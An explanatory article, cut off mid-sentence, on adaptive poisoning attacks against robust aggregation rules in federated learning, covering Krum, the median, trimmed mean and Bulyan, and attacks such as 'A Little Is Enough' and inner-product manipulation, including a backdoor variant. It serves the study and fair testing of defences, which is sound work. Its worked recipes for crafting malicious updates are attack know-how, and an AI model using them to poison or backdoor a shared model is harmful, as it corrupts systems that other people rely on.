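# Adaptive attacks on robust aggregation and how to test a defence fairly

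## Robust aggregation and attackers who know the rule

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the clients that hold them, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client uses its own data to compute a change to the shared model, called an update, and sends it to a central server. The server combines the updates, adjusts the model and begins another round. By 2019, Google was using the method for its phone keyboard and Apple for the voice classifier behind "Hey Siri", according to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

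The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot directly tell honest updates from malicious ones. Robust aggregation replaces the plain average of the updates with a function that should stay close to the average of the honest updates, even when a minority of clients send arbitrary ones. An attacker who knows which function the server uses can design updates against it. This is called an adaptive attack, and a serious test of a defence must include one.

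### One round, and one bad client

Avent and colleagues break a training round into five steps. The server picks the clients that will take part. It sends them the current model weights and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data and obtains an update, usually a gradient (the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, so that a step the other way reduces it) or the change in weights after some local training. The server aggregates the updates into a single vector, and then applies that vector to the model. Write θₜ for the weights in round t, g₁, …, gₙ for the updates of the n clients, taken here as gradients, and η for the step size. Then

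θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · F(g₁, …, gₙ)

where F is the aggregation rule. With phones as clients ("cross-device" learning), the server typically draws 50 to 5,000 devices per round from a population of a million or more, for 500 to 10,000 rounds, and a given phone may take part once or not at all. With organisations as clients ("cross-silo" learning), there are perhaps a few dozen and they normally all take part every time.

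The ordinary choice of F is the average. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious client can make the average come out as any vector it wants. The proof takes one line. To force the result U, the malicious client sends

gₙ = n·U − (g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁)

and the honest terms cancel. Take eight honest clients whose updates, in a single coordinate, are 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 1.0, 1.0, 1.05, 1.1 and 1.2. They average exactly 1.0. A ninth client that wants the average to be −5 sends −53, since (8 − 53)/9 = −5. The same trick defeats any fixed weighted sum in which every client has some weight. Hitting the target exactly requires knowledge of the honest updates, but an attacker without it can simply send something enormous: two malicious clients that each send 100 alongside the eight honest ones drag the mean to 20.8.

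The literature calls clients that may send anything "Byzantine", after a classic problem in distributed computing about generals with traitors among them.

### Krum, Multi-Krum, median and trimmed mean

An obvious repair is to pick the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this fails as soon as two malicious clients cooperate. If one sends 100 and the other sends 12, the 100 pulls the average of all ten values up to 12. The sum of squared distances to a set of points is always smallest at their average, so the rule selects 12, a malicious value far from every honest one.

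Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed instead, counts only near neighbours. (The name is that of a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire.) Let f be the largest number of malicious clients that the server wants to tolerate. Each update receives a score,

s(i) = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates gⱼ closest to gᵢ

and Krum returns the update with the lowest score. If two tie, the client with the lower number wins. The guarantee requires n > 2f + 2.

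The proof depends on the number of neighbours being n − f − 2. Each honest update then has f + 1 other updates that are not its neighbours, and at most f of those can be malicious. At least one is therefore honest, and it lies at least as far away as every neighbour, including any malicious ones. If Krum selects a malicious update, that update must have scored no worse than the honest ones, so the distances between honest updates limit how far off it can be.

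In the example, n = 10 and f = 2, so each score sums over six neighbours. The honest values 0.95 and 1.05 tie at 0.0625, the two values of 1.0 score 0.065, and each value of 100 scores about 49,000. With the clients numbered in ascending order of value, Krum returns 0.95.

That is a safe answer and a wasteful one, since it throws away nine updates out of ten. Multi-Krum averages m of them:

F = (1/m) · Σ gᵢ, summed over the m selected updates

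Multi-Krum has two versions. In the original, the server runs Krum, sets aside the selected update and repeats until it has m updates, which requires n − m > 2f + 2. The faster version computes the scores once and takes the m updates with the lowest scores. In the example with m = 3, both versions select 0.95, 1.05 and one of the values of 1.0, and return 1.0. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for the repeated version and left the one-pass version open. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) settled the question nine years later in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, by which time practitioners had long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum for its better accuracy. Bareilles and colleagues count one more neighbour in the score than the original paper does, so plain Krum returns 1.0 in the example rather than 0.95.

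Two other common rules ignore distances between whole vectors and treat each coordinate separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both. Write gᵢₖ for the k-th coordinate of client i's update. The coordinate-wise median is

F(g₁, …, gₙ)ₖ = median(g₁ₖ, …, gₙₖ)

For the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the server sorts the n values of coordinate k, drops the b largest and the b smallest, and averages the rest:

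F(g₁, …, gₙ)ₖ = 1/(n − 2b) · Σ gᵢₖ, summed over the values that remain

To guard against f malicious clients, a server usually sets b = f. All of these rules remain in use. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for testing robust federated learning, includes Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean among its ten robust rules.

### The damage that remains

On the eight honest values and two values of 100, the median is 1.025 and the trimmed mean, with two values dropped at each end, is 1.05. Both are much closer than the ordinary mean of 20.8 to the honest mean of 1.0, but still slightly above it. The trimmed mean dropped both malicious values, but it also dropped the honest 0.8 and 0.9 while keeping the honest 1.1 and 1.2. The median rose for much the same reason.

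If the two malicious clients send 1.2 instead of 100, both rules return exactly what they returned before. The attack has the same effect with values inside the honest range, which leave no outliers for a filter to detect.

How large can the remaining error get? Bareilles and colleagues measure it with a single number for each rule:

κ(F) = the largest possible value of ‖F(g₁, …, gₙ) − ḡ‖² / V

Here ḡ is the mean of the honest updates and V is their variance, the average squared distance from ḡ. The maximum is over all possible updates and every choice of n − f of them as the honest ones. Every rule that is robust at all has a κ of at least f/(n − 2f).

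Suppose, for example, that eight of ten clients send 0 and two send 1. If the eight are the honest ones, they agree perfectly, and a robust rule has to return 0. But the server would see the same ten numbers if the two clients at 1 were honest and two of those at 0 were malicious. The honest mean would then be 0.25 and the honest variance 0.1875, so the squared error of returning 0, divided by the honest variance, would be 0.25² / 0.1875 = 1/3. This equals f/(n − 2f) for n = 10 and f = 2. A more sophisticated rule would not help, because the input is identical in both cases. For the same n and f, the bounds of Bareilles and colleagues place Krum between 1 and about 7.8 on this scale, and Multi-Krum with m = 8 between about 1.3 and 4.4. The exact values within these ranges are still unknown, even though Krum dates from 2017.

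Yin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a statistical route. Suppose each client holds k training examples and the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Then, constants and logarithms aside, no algorithm can guarantee an error below

(1/√k) · (f/n + 1/√n)

More clients shrink the second term. They do nothing to the first for as long as the attacker keeps the same share of them.

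The error is bounded in proportion to the spread of the honest updates, but that bound may still be too large if the true gradient is small. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives a toy example with three honest gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1, and two malicious ones of −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, the lowest honest value, which has the wrong sign, so the server takes a step uphill. This can happen in ordinary training because the true gradient shrinks as the model approaches a good solution, while the noise in the clients' gradients need not. Blanchard and colleagues' theorem for Krum accounts for this by requiring the true gradient to be larger than the honest spread multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of clients and the square root of the number of coordinates. The theorem therefore guarantees only that training reaches a region where the gradient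 is small. Inside that region, malicious clients can use the noise to bias the server's choice.

Heterogeneous data, where clients hold different kinds of examples, widen the spread of honest updates from the start. González and colleagues note that a robust rule may then also mistake honest updates for outliers and discard them.

### Goal, capability, knowledge

A claim that a rule is robust means little without a description of the attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask that this description cover the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They write about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause errors in a trained model, but the scheme also applies to attacks on training. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the same headings for both kinds of attack.

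Attackers have two main kinds of goal. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor attack leaves normal accuracy high but causes errors the attacker has chosen, such as labelling green cars as birds whenever a small mark appears in the picture. Avent and colleagues describe a continuum between the two, since an attack can also degrade the model for everyone except a favoured group.

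An attacker's capability covers how many clients it controls, how often they take part and what they may send. Robust rules assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious (f < n/2), because otherwise the server has no honest majority. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update and can send any vector. Data poisoning is much more restricted, because the attacker can only corrupt a client's training data and must accept whatever update the training program then produces. A single client also has far more influence among twenty hospitals than among a hundred million phones.

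*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) distinguishes four types of attacker, according to whether they know the server's aggregation algorithm, which it abbreviates as "AGR", and whether they know the updates that honest clients send in the current round. Earlier papers tended not to separate these two kinds of knowledge.

| Attacker | Knows the rule | Knows the honest updates |
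|---|---|---|
| agr-updates | yes | yes |
| agr-only | yes | no |
| updates-only | no | yes |
| agnostic | no | no |

All four attackers know the current global model, because the server sends it to every participating client. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr acknowledge that the first, the full-knowledge attacker, has limited practical significance, but they include it because it lets a server operator find out how badly an aggregation rule can fail.

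An attacker who cannot see the honest updates can estimate them. The malicious clients hold ordinary data of their own, so each can run the training program honestly and obtain the update it would have sent if it were honest. These clean updates are a small sample of what honest clients produce, so the attacker can use their average and spread to estimate those of the honest updates. An attacker who also knows the aggregation rule can run a private copy of it on the sample plus a candidate malicious update, then adjust the candidate based on the result.

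Suppose the two malicious clients in the running example hold data that would give 0.9 and 1.1. The attacker would then estimate a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while the true values are 1.0 and about 0.115. If the clients' data gave 1.1 and 1.2, the attacker would estimate a mean of 1.15. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on how many clients the attacker controls and how closely their data resemble everyone else's, so heterogeneous data make the estimate less reliable.

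### What "adaptive" means

In security testing, "adaptive" describes how an attack was designed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke published defences against adversarial examples, defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the defenders later change their method, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive and someone has to design a new one. Carlini and colleagues use the word in the same way, and add that running even strong existing attacks at their default settings is not enough, because their inventors tuned them against other defences.

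The attackers in *Fall of Empires* are "omniscient" in that they can spy on the honest workers and read their gradients. An attacker can have this access without tailoring its attack to the aggregation rule.

"Adaptive" can also describe how an attacker behaves over time. Avent and colleagues list "adaptability" among an attacker's capabilities and distinguish a static attacker, who fixes the attack's parameters at the start, from a dynamic one, who changes them during training. The distinction matters only if a malicious client takes part more than once. Cryptographers use the word differently. In *Flamingo* (2023), a protocol for adding up clients' updates without revealing any one of them, an adaptive adversary is one that changes which parties it has compromised while the protocol runs.

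An attack can be adaptive in the design sense, omniscient or adjusting over time without being either of the others:

- An attacker knows that the server uses a trimmed mean. It estimates the honest range from its own clean data and sends a value near the top of that range, by the same recipe in every round. This attack is adaptive in design. It sees no honest update and never adjusts.
- An attacker reads every honest update and always sends the negative of their mean, whatever the server's rule. This one is omniscient and nothing else. Against the trimmed mean in the example it achieves a shift from 1.0 to 0.95, the same size as two crude values of 100 achieve.
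- An attacker knows neither the rule nor the updates, but tests each new global model on its own data. It pushes harder when accuracy holds up and keeps its setting when accuracy falls. This attack adjusts over time and has no other advantage.

Real attacks often combine these properties, so it is useful to ask how much of the attack depends on the defence. González and colleagues offer "adaptive" versions of two older attacks, each with one adjustable strength. Their library tries a range of strengths, runs the server's rule on the honest updates together with each candidate, and keeps the strength that moves the result farthest from the honest mean. The resulting attack is adaptive in the design sense and also omniscient. However, only the strength adapts to the defence, while the direction of the malicious update still comes from an attack written for other purposes. A rule that happens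 to resist that direction will therefore look better than it is.

### Why a test should assume that the attacker knows the rule

A defence should be tested on the assumption that attackers know the aggregation rule, even if the server's operator wants to keep it secret. Cryptographers have long made the same assumption about ciphers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs stated that a military cipher must not depend on secrecy of the system, and must cause no trouble if the system falls into enemy hands. Only the key stays secret, and it is small and easy to change. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning. They allow a defence to keep a secret if its owner can easily replace it after a leak and if an attacker who uses the system cannot extract it. Random numbers that the server draws afresh in each round would meet both conditions.

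The choice of aggregation rule is hard to keep secret, and changing it gives little protection. There are few enough well-known rules that an attacker can prepare for each of them. A client can also learn about the rule from the models it receives. If it takes part in two successive rounds, it receives both θₜ and θₜ₊₁, and their difference is the server's aggregate multiplied by the step size. Under Krum, that aggregate is a single client's update, so a malicious client that finds its own update there, unmixed with others, has learned a good deal about how the server works. Momentum or added noise on the server would obscure this evidence, though a patient attacker can observe many rounds.

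Hiding the aggregation rule may not help much, even when the rule stays secret. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr accept that a platform can hide its rule, and they built attacks for that case. In one of their image-classification tests, attackers without access to the honest updates lowered the model's accuracy by 45.6 percentage points when they knew the rule and by 44.5 when they did not.

An attacker who knows the rule can do anything that an ignorant attacker can, so it can cause at least as much damage in the worst case. A rule that withstands the informed attacker therefore withstands the ignorant one too, but the reverse is not necessarily true. NIST gives this as the main reason for analysing attackers with full knowledge, even though that is a strong assumption.

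The argument is about the best possible attack, but a tester only has the best attack found so far. A poorly designed attack that uses full knowledge can do less harm than a simple one that uses none. Tests should include simple attacks because this result is a sign that the tester's search fell short.

Blanchard and colleagues prove their theorems for malicious workers who know the server's aggregation rule, know every vector the other workers propose, and cooperate with one another. Yin and colleagues likewise allow malicious workers complete knowledge of the system and the learning algorithm. An experiment with attackers who do not know the rule therefore tests a defence against weaker attackers than these theorems cover.

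An attacker who knows the aggregation rule does not necessarily see the honest updates. Those change every round, and a client ordinarily cannot read another client's messages to the server. By the standard of Carlini and colleagues, the updates look much more like a secret key than a public cipher. Any test can reasonably assume by default that the attacker knows the rule, but assuming that the attacker also knows the honest updates needs a separate justification.

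## Small shifts hidden in the spread of honest updates

The first experiments with robust rules used attacks that were easy to spot or poorly aimed. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against clients that sent the opposite of the gradient, greatly scaled up. Yin and colleagues tested the median against clients that trained on digits relabelled from y to 9 − y. The rules held up in both tests. In 2018 and 2019, three papers showed that a malicious client can do more harm by staying close to the honest updates, because these already differ from one another and a small malicious shift is hard to tell apart from that variation.

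### One bad coordinate, and Bulyan

Krum compares whole updates by distance, and distance adds up the disagreements over all coordinates. Suppose a model has d coordinates, and honest updates vary around their mean with standard deviation σ in each. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2dσ². Now take a malicious update that equals the honest mean everywhere except in one coordinate, where it is off by γ. Its squared distance to a typical honest update is about dσ² + γ², so it is no farther from the honest updates than they are from each other as long as

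γ ≤ √d · σ

In a small network with 80,000 weights, this permits an error of about 283 standard deviations in a single weight, and with a million weights the figure rises to 1,000.

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) turned this into an attack. The attacker estimates an honest update, adds an amount γ to one coordinate, and uses its knowledge of the server's rule to find the largest γ that the rule still accepts. Convergence proofs do not rule this out, because they guarantee only a small gradient, and a neural network can have a small gradient and still be useless. The attack did severe damage on the standard image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

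A coordinate-wise median would have thrown out the extreme value at once. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of rule in a new one, Bulyan, which works in two steps:

1. The server runs Krum (or a similar rule) repeatedly, each time moving the winning update into a selection, until the selection holds n − 2f updates.
2. For each coordinate separately, the server finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it.

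Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so fewer than a quarter of the clients can be malicious. With 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, it selects 27 updates, at least 15 of them honest, and then averages just three values in each coordinate. Because most of the selected updates are honest, the median in each coordinate stays within the range of honest values. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that this reduces the attacker's leeway in a coordinate from order √d to order 1/√d.

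Bulyan limits the error in each coordinate but not the number of coordinates with an error. A shift of one standard deviation in each of the 80,000 coordinates has the same Euclidean length as a shift of 283 standard deviations in a single coordinate.

### A little in every coordinate

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, built their attack from such shifts. The malicious clients use their own clean updates to estimate the honest mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of every coordinate k, and then they all send the same vector:

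μₖ + z · σₖ for every k

An honest update also differs from the mean by about σₖ in a typical coordinate, but its errors have random signs, so they largely cancel across clients and rounds. The malicious errors always have the same sign, so they accumulate.

The attacker wants z as large as possible without giving up control of the median. To hold a majority, the f malicious values need some honest values lying even farther out than they do. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) calls the clients behind these values "supporters". The number of supporters required is

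q = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

If honest values follow a normal distribution, the attacker should choose z so that about q of the n − f honest values lie beyond it. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, this gives

z = the largest value with Φ(z) < (n − f − q)/(n − f)

With 50 clients, 24 of them malicious, a majority is 26, so the attacker needs two of the 26 honest clients as supporters. The fraction of honest clients it doesn't need is 24/26 ≈ 0.923, which gives z ≈ 1.43. In a coordinate where the honest mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.1, all 24 malicious clients would send 1.0 + 1.43 × 0.1 = 1.143.

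The arXiv version of the paper gives 1.75 for this example because its formula has (n − q)/n on the right-hand side. This is a mistake, because it counts the malicious clients among those whose values follow the normal distribution. On average, only one of the 26 honest values lies beyond 1.75 standard deviations, while two lie beyond 1.43. The published NeurIPS reviews of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) quote the fraction with n − f in place of n. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) also uses that fraction and obtains z ≈ 1.06 for 25 clients, 11 of them malicious.

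Even with the corrected value, the median equals the malicious value only when two or more of the 26 honest values lie beyond 1.43, which happens in about 60% of coordinates. In the rest, the median falls slightly short of the malicious value but is still at or near the top of the honest values below it, so the attack is only slightly weaker.

Krum is vulnerable for another reason. The squared distance from a malicious update to an honest one is about (1 + z²)dσ², compared with 2dσ² between two honest ones, so for z below 1 the malicious update is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other. Submitting identical malicious updates also lowers their Krum scores. With 51 clients, ten malicious and z = 1, each score sums over 39 neighbours. For a malicious update, nine of those are copies at distance zero, so its score is about 60dσ². An honest update scores about 78dσ², so Krum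 selects a malicious one.

#### The experiments

Baruch and colleagues used 51 clients and gave them all data from the same distribution. Their MNIST model had one hidden layer and reached 96.1% accuracy without an attack. Their CIFAR-10 model, a seven-layer convolutional network with about a million weights, reached 59.6%, well below good classifiers of the time.

The first experiment measured how much shift a model can tolerate by moving every client's parameters with no defence in place. A shift of half a standard deviation cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4%, and a shift of 1.5 standard deviations cut it to 17.5%. The MNIST model was more robust and still reached 77.8% at 1.5 standard deviations.

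In the main CIFAR-10 test, 20% of clients were malicious and z was 1. The paper reports losses as percentages of the original accuracy, not percentage points, since accuracy started at 59.6% and could not fall by 66 points. The last column converts these losses into attack impact, which is accuracy without the attack minus accuracy under it.

| Aggregation rule | Share of accuracy lost | Attack impact, in points |
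|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | about 17 |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 27 |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 31 |
| Krum | 66% | about 39 |

Every robust rule did worse than the plain average, which has no defence. The plain average dilutes the attack, since 20% of clients shifting by one standard deviation move the mean by only 0.2 standard deviations. Krum can use a single malicious update as the result for the whole round, and its accuracy fell by a third with only 5% of clients malicious. The plain average is still unsafe, because one client can ruin it with a large enough update.

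The attack strengths used in these tests do not follow from the formula. The MNIST test had 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, so the attacker needs 14 supporters and the corrected formula allows z ≈ 0.36. Baruch and colleagues used 1.5 and the attack still worked, so an attacker can do harm without capturing the median. Bulyan's first step, which selects 27 updates, also permits a larger z. If all 12 malicious updates are selected, the attacker needs only two supporters among the 15 honest ones, and the permitted z rises to about 1.1.

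With a smaller share of malicious clients, the formula may allow no shift at all. For example, it gives z = 0 when two of ten clients are malicious. *FedSECA* (2024) reports that the computed value was ineffective in a cross-silo setting, and sets z slightly above 1 by hand. A test that takes z from the formula may therefore use a much weaker attack than the original experiments did.

#### The backdoor version

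The same range of shifts can hide a backdoor. The attacker starts from the estimated honest mean and trains on images that carry a trigger, with a penalty for moving any coordinate by more than z standard deviations, then clips any coordinate still outside that range. In the tests, the trigger was a 5 × 5 block of bright pixels in a corner, the target label was 0, and z was 0.2.

On MNIST, the models trained with trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of images with the trigger, while normal accuracy fell by less than one point. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 81% to 95% of such images, and normal accuracy fell to between 52% and 56%. Plain averaging again did better, with the backdoor working on 37% of these images on MNIST and 7% on CIFAR-10. But in another MNIST test with larger shifts, the backdoor worked every time against plain averaging.

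### A step in the wrong direction

*Fall of Empires* approaches the problem from the direction of the aggregate. Let g be the true gradient and F the server's aggregate. After a small step of size η, the loss changes by about

−η · ⟨g, F⟩

where ⟨g, F⟩ is the inner product, obtained by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. If it is positive, the loss falls. If it is negative, the model gets worse.

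Suppose the gradient early in training is g = (3, 3) and malicious clients add an error of (−0.15, −0.1). The aggregate is (2.85, 2.9) and its inner product with g is 17.25, so the attack hardly matters. Later the gradient has shrunk to (0.1, 0.1). The same error now gives an aggregate of (−0.05, 0) and an inner product of −0.005, so the server steps uphill. The distance between aggregate and gradient is 0.18 in both cases, but an error can reverse the direction only if it is longer than the gradient, whose length in the second case is 0.14.

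*Fall of Empires* accordingly proposes a different standard for robustness, that the expected inner product must never be negative, and an attack aimed at breaking it. All malicious clients send

−ε · (mean of the honest updates)

where ε > 0 sets the strength. The best strength depends on the rule.

Against the median, ε should be large. With 12 malicious clients out of 25, the malicious values in a coordinate can all lie to one side of the 13 honest ones, which makes the median the most extreme honest value on that side. According to the paper's theorem, the attack can reverse the aggregate when every coordinate of the true gradient is smaller than σ/√(n − f − 1), here about 0.29σ. For normally distributed gradients the condition is much looser, because the lowest of 13 values lies on average 1.67σ below the mean.

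ε should be small against Krum, so that the malicious updates stay near the honest ones. With 11 malicious clients out of 25, each score sums over 12 neighbours. Each malicious update has ten copies of itself at distance zero, so only two honest neighbours add anything to its score. In the paper's one-dimensional example, six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three malicious ones send −0.1. The malicious updates score 0.0244 and the best honest one scores 0.0304. Krum picks the lowest score, so it returns −0.1, although the honest mean is about 0.22.

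The attack works in far more cases than the theorem for Krum covers. At ε = 0.1, the theorem requires more than 884 honest clients, but the experiments had only 14.

Those experiments trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, and started the attack only after training had made some progress. The median failed at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 10. It also stalled at ε = 0, when the malicious clients sent only zeros. With 12 zeros among 25 values, the median of a coordinate is zero unless all 13 honest clients agree on its sign. Krum failed at small values of ε and even at ε = 1, but withstood ε = 10.

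This explains why the earlier tests had found no problem. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum against nearly the same attack, but with a large ε, which Krum handles well. Yin and colleagues had used flipped labels, which probably scattered the malicious values on both sides of the honest ones, where they partly cancelled. *Fall of Empires* tested both rules only with the largest number of malicious clients they are meant to tolerate, so its experiments do not show how the attack performs when 10% or 20% of clients are malicious.

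### The assumption about variance

None of this contradicts the proofs behind Krum and the median, and *Fall of Empires* says so explicitly. The proofs have conditions, and training often fails to meet them. For Krum the condition is

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖

Here η(n, f) is a factor that depends only on the numbers of clients (it is not the step size), and √d · σ is the typical distance between one honest update and the true gradient. Blanchard and colleagues define the factor as

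η(n, f)² = 2 · (n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2))

For 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, the factor is about 23, so the true gradient must be more than 23 times as long as the typical error in one client's estimate of it. For 25 clients, 11 of them malicious, the factor is about 59.

Clients can reduce σ by averaging over more examples in each step, but σ falls only with the square root of that number, so offsetting a factor of 23 takes over 500 times as many examples. Even then, the condition fails once g is small enough.

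*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) proposes a direct check. It measures the ratio of variance to gradient length over the first 100 steps of training, at several batch sizes, and compares it with the limit that each rule's proof requires. The guarantee no longer holds when the ratio exceeds that limit, and the paper shows that an attacker can then lower the model's accuracy. In the conference version of their paper, Baruch and colleagues report that the variance is high enough for their attack even on MNIST, one of the easiest image datasets.

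A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the result was a tautology, since it showed that defences fail outside their working hypothesis. The NeurIPS summary of the reviews also noted that some of the attacked methods might still be robust in their original setting. Both points are fair with respect to the theorems. But people had proposed these rules for training neural networks, and the attacks refuted the belief that the theorems covered such training by working on ordinary networks and datasets.

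A cleverer rule of the same kind cannot remove the problem entirely. In the earlier example behind the lower bound of Bareilles and colleagues, eight clients are at 0 and two are at 1. If we lower every value by 0.1, a robust rule has to return −0.1, but the honest mean may be 0.15, which has the opposite sign.

A defence therefore needs either more information or less noise. DRACO gets more information by having several clients compute the same gradients so that the server can compare them, and it makes no assumption about how attackers behave. It does not suit federated learning, because no other client has the data needed to repeat the computation. Momentum is more practical, and reduces noise by averaging each client's updates over many rounds. Heterogeneous data weaken any defence that relies on reducing noise, because they add differences between clients that larger batches cannot average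 away.

### What each attacker has to know

The single-coordinate attack depends most on knowing the rule, because the attacker uses it to find the largest error the rule will accept. *A Little Is Enough* needs only the honest mean and standard deviation, and Baruch and colleagues used the same malicious vector against every defence. They present the attack as one by clients who see no one else's updates, but Shejwalkar and Houmansadr classify it as assuming full knowledge of the honest updates. The experiments do not clearly settle the matter, and a NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper never said whether its 12 malicious clients could see the others' updates.

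An attacker using inner product manipulation needs the mean of the honest updates to set the attack's direction. Knowing the aggregation rule helps the attacker choose the strength, ε, but less than the advice "large for the median, small for Krum" suggests. Both rules failed at ε = 0.1, so an attacker could have used that value without knowing which of the two the server was running.

Both attacks are still standard tests, and *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) includes them among its four, but their reputations have changed. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) described *A Little Is Enough* as the hardest attack in earlier work, but later comparisons found it weak. In one test, González and colleagues used a trimmed mean with two preprocessing steps, ten honest clients, two malicious ones and very heterogeneous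 data. This defence performed well against a version of *A Little Is Enough* with tuned strength, but did worse against the two other attacks they tried.

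## Attacks optimised against a known rule

Most attacks from 2018 and 2019 set their strength by a formula or by hand. An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can instead run a private copy of it and search for the malicious update that does the most harm. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, wrote this search as an optimisation problem for Krum, the trimmed mean and the median. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr turned it into a general method in 2021, and their version is now a standard test. It is the only entry under "adaptive attacks" in Blades, a benchmark suite for robust federated learning.

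### Pushing every weight backwards

Fang and colleagues start from the step that the model would take if nobody attacked. For each weight k, let sₖ be +1 if that step would raise the weight and −1 if it would lower it. Write θₖ for the weight after an honest round and θ′ₖ for the weight after an attacked one. In every round, the malicious clients choose their updates to maximise

Σ sₖ · (θₖ − θ′ₖ), summed over all weights

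Fang and colleagues call the attacker's goal "directed deviation". The attacker gains when a weight moves less than it should, and gains more when the weight moves the opposite way.

In the running example, the honest gradient is positive, so the attacker wants the aggregate to be as low as possible. The best attack on the trimmed mean is to send any two values below 0.8, which makes the aggregate 0.95. Any such pair works equally well, but Fang and colleagues keep the malicious values fairly close to the honest range so that they do not stand out. They use the same attack on the median.

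An attacker who cannot see the honest updates has to estimate both their range and the sign sₖ. For the range, the attacker computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its own clean updates in each coordinate and sends values between 3σ and 4σ from μ. If there are 80 honest clients and their values follow a normal distribution, a value 3σ from μ lies beyond all of them with a probability of about 0.90, and one 4σ from μ with a probability of 0.998. The signs are harder to estimate. In a test on MNIST with a fifth of the clients malicious, the attacker guessed 72% of the signs correctly with 50 clients and 76% with 100, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

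Krum returns one client's update, so the attacker has to make it return a malicious one. Fang and colleagues consider only candidates of the form

θₜ − λ · s

The candidate is the model that the clients have just received, with every weight moved by the same amount λ against the direction of training. The clients here send whole models instead of gradients, which makes no difference to these rules. The other malicious clients send near-copies of the candidate, which lowers its Krum score.

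The attacker first sets λ to an upper bound, which Fang and colleagues derive from the distances between honest models, then halves λ until Krum selects the candidate. An attacker who cannot see the honest models runs Krum on their own clean models plus the candidate, and adds more copies of the candidate if Krum keeps rejecting it.

The experiments used 100 clients with moderately heterogeneous data, 20 of them malicious. For logistic regression on MNIST, the attack impacts in percentage points were:

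| Aggregation rule | Attacker sees the honest updates | Attacker does not see them | Does not see them and assumes the wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 66 | 58 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 40 | 11 | 3 |
| Median | 16 | 6 | 5 |

In the last column, the attacker targeted the trimmed mean when the server ran Krum, and Krum in the other two cases. Fang and colleagues also report that their trimmed-mean attack "transfers" well to the median, but they use the same attack against the median itself, so that result is no evidence about attackers who guess the server's rule wrong.

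The attacks also worked on neural networks. On MNIST, Krum's error rate rose from 11% to 77%. On a set of tissue images from cancer patients, the trimmed mean's error rate rose from 17% to 69%, whether or not the attacker could see the honest updates. Random noise had little effect on MNIST. Corrupting the training data instead of the updates was also weak. Fang and colleagues used ten days of GPU time to make 240 poisoned examples, which raised the trimmed mean's error rate by at most one percentage point, while their own attack raised it by 15 to 20.

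According to Fang and colleagues, the theoretical guarantees for these rules cover logistic regression, so the complexity of neural networks cannot explain the damage in the table. The guarantees still hold under the attack, but they bound the error only up to a constant factor, which can be large enough to make a model useless.

One of their comparisons shows that an attack can move the aggregate a long way without harming the model. They tried a plain "deviation" goal, which rewards any shift regardless of direction. Against the trimmed mean and the median, it left error rates slightly lower than with no attack. The attacker chose whichever side gave the larger shift in each coordinate, and that side probably varied from round to round, so the shifts cancelled. Against Krum, the plain goal did slightly better than the directed one, with an impact of 73 points compared with 66. In the Krum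 version, the attacker lowered every weight by the same amount in every round, so the shifts could add up.

### The honest mean plus γ times a direction

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr do start from distance. Let ḡ be the mean of the honest updates that the attacker knows or has estimated, and let all f malicious clients send the same vector m. The goal in each round is to maximise

‖ḡ − F(m, …, m, gᶠ⁺¹, …, gⁿ)‖

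where F is the server's rule and gᶠ⁺¹, …, gⁿ are the honest updates. Robust rules generally have no usable derivative, so the attacker cannot solve this by following a gradient. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr simplify the problem by fixing a direction p in advance and writing

m = ḡ + γ · p

Now only the number γ is left to find. They propose three directions:

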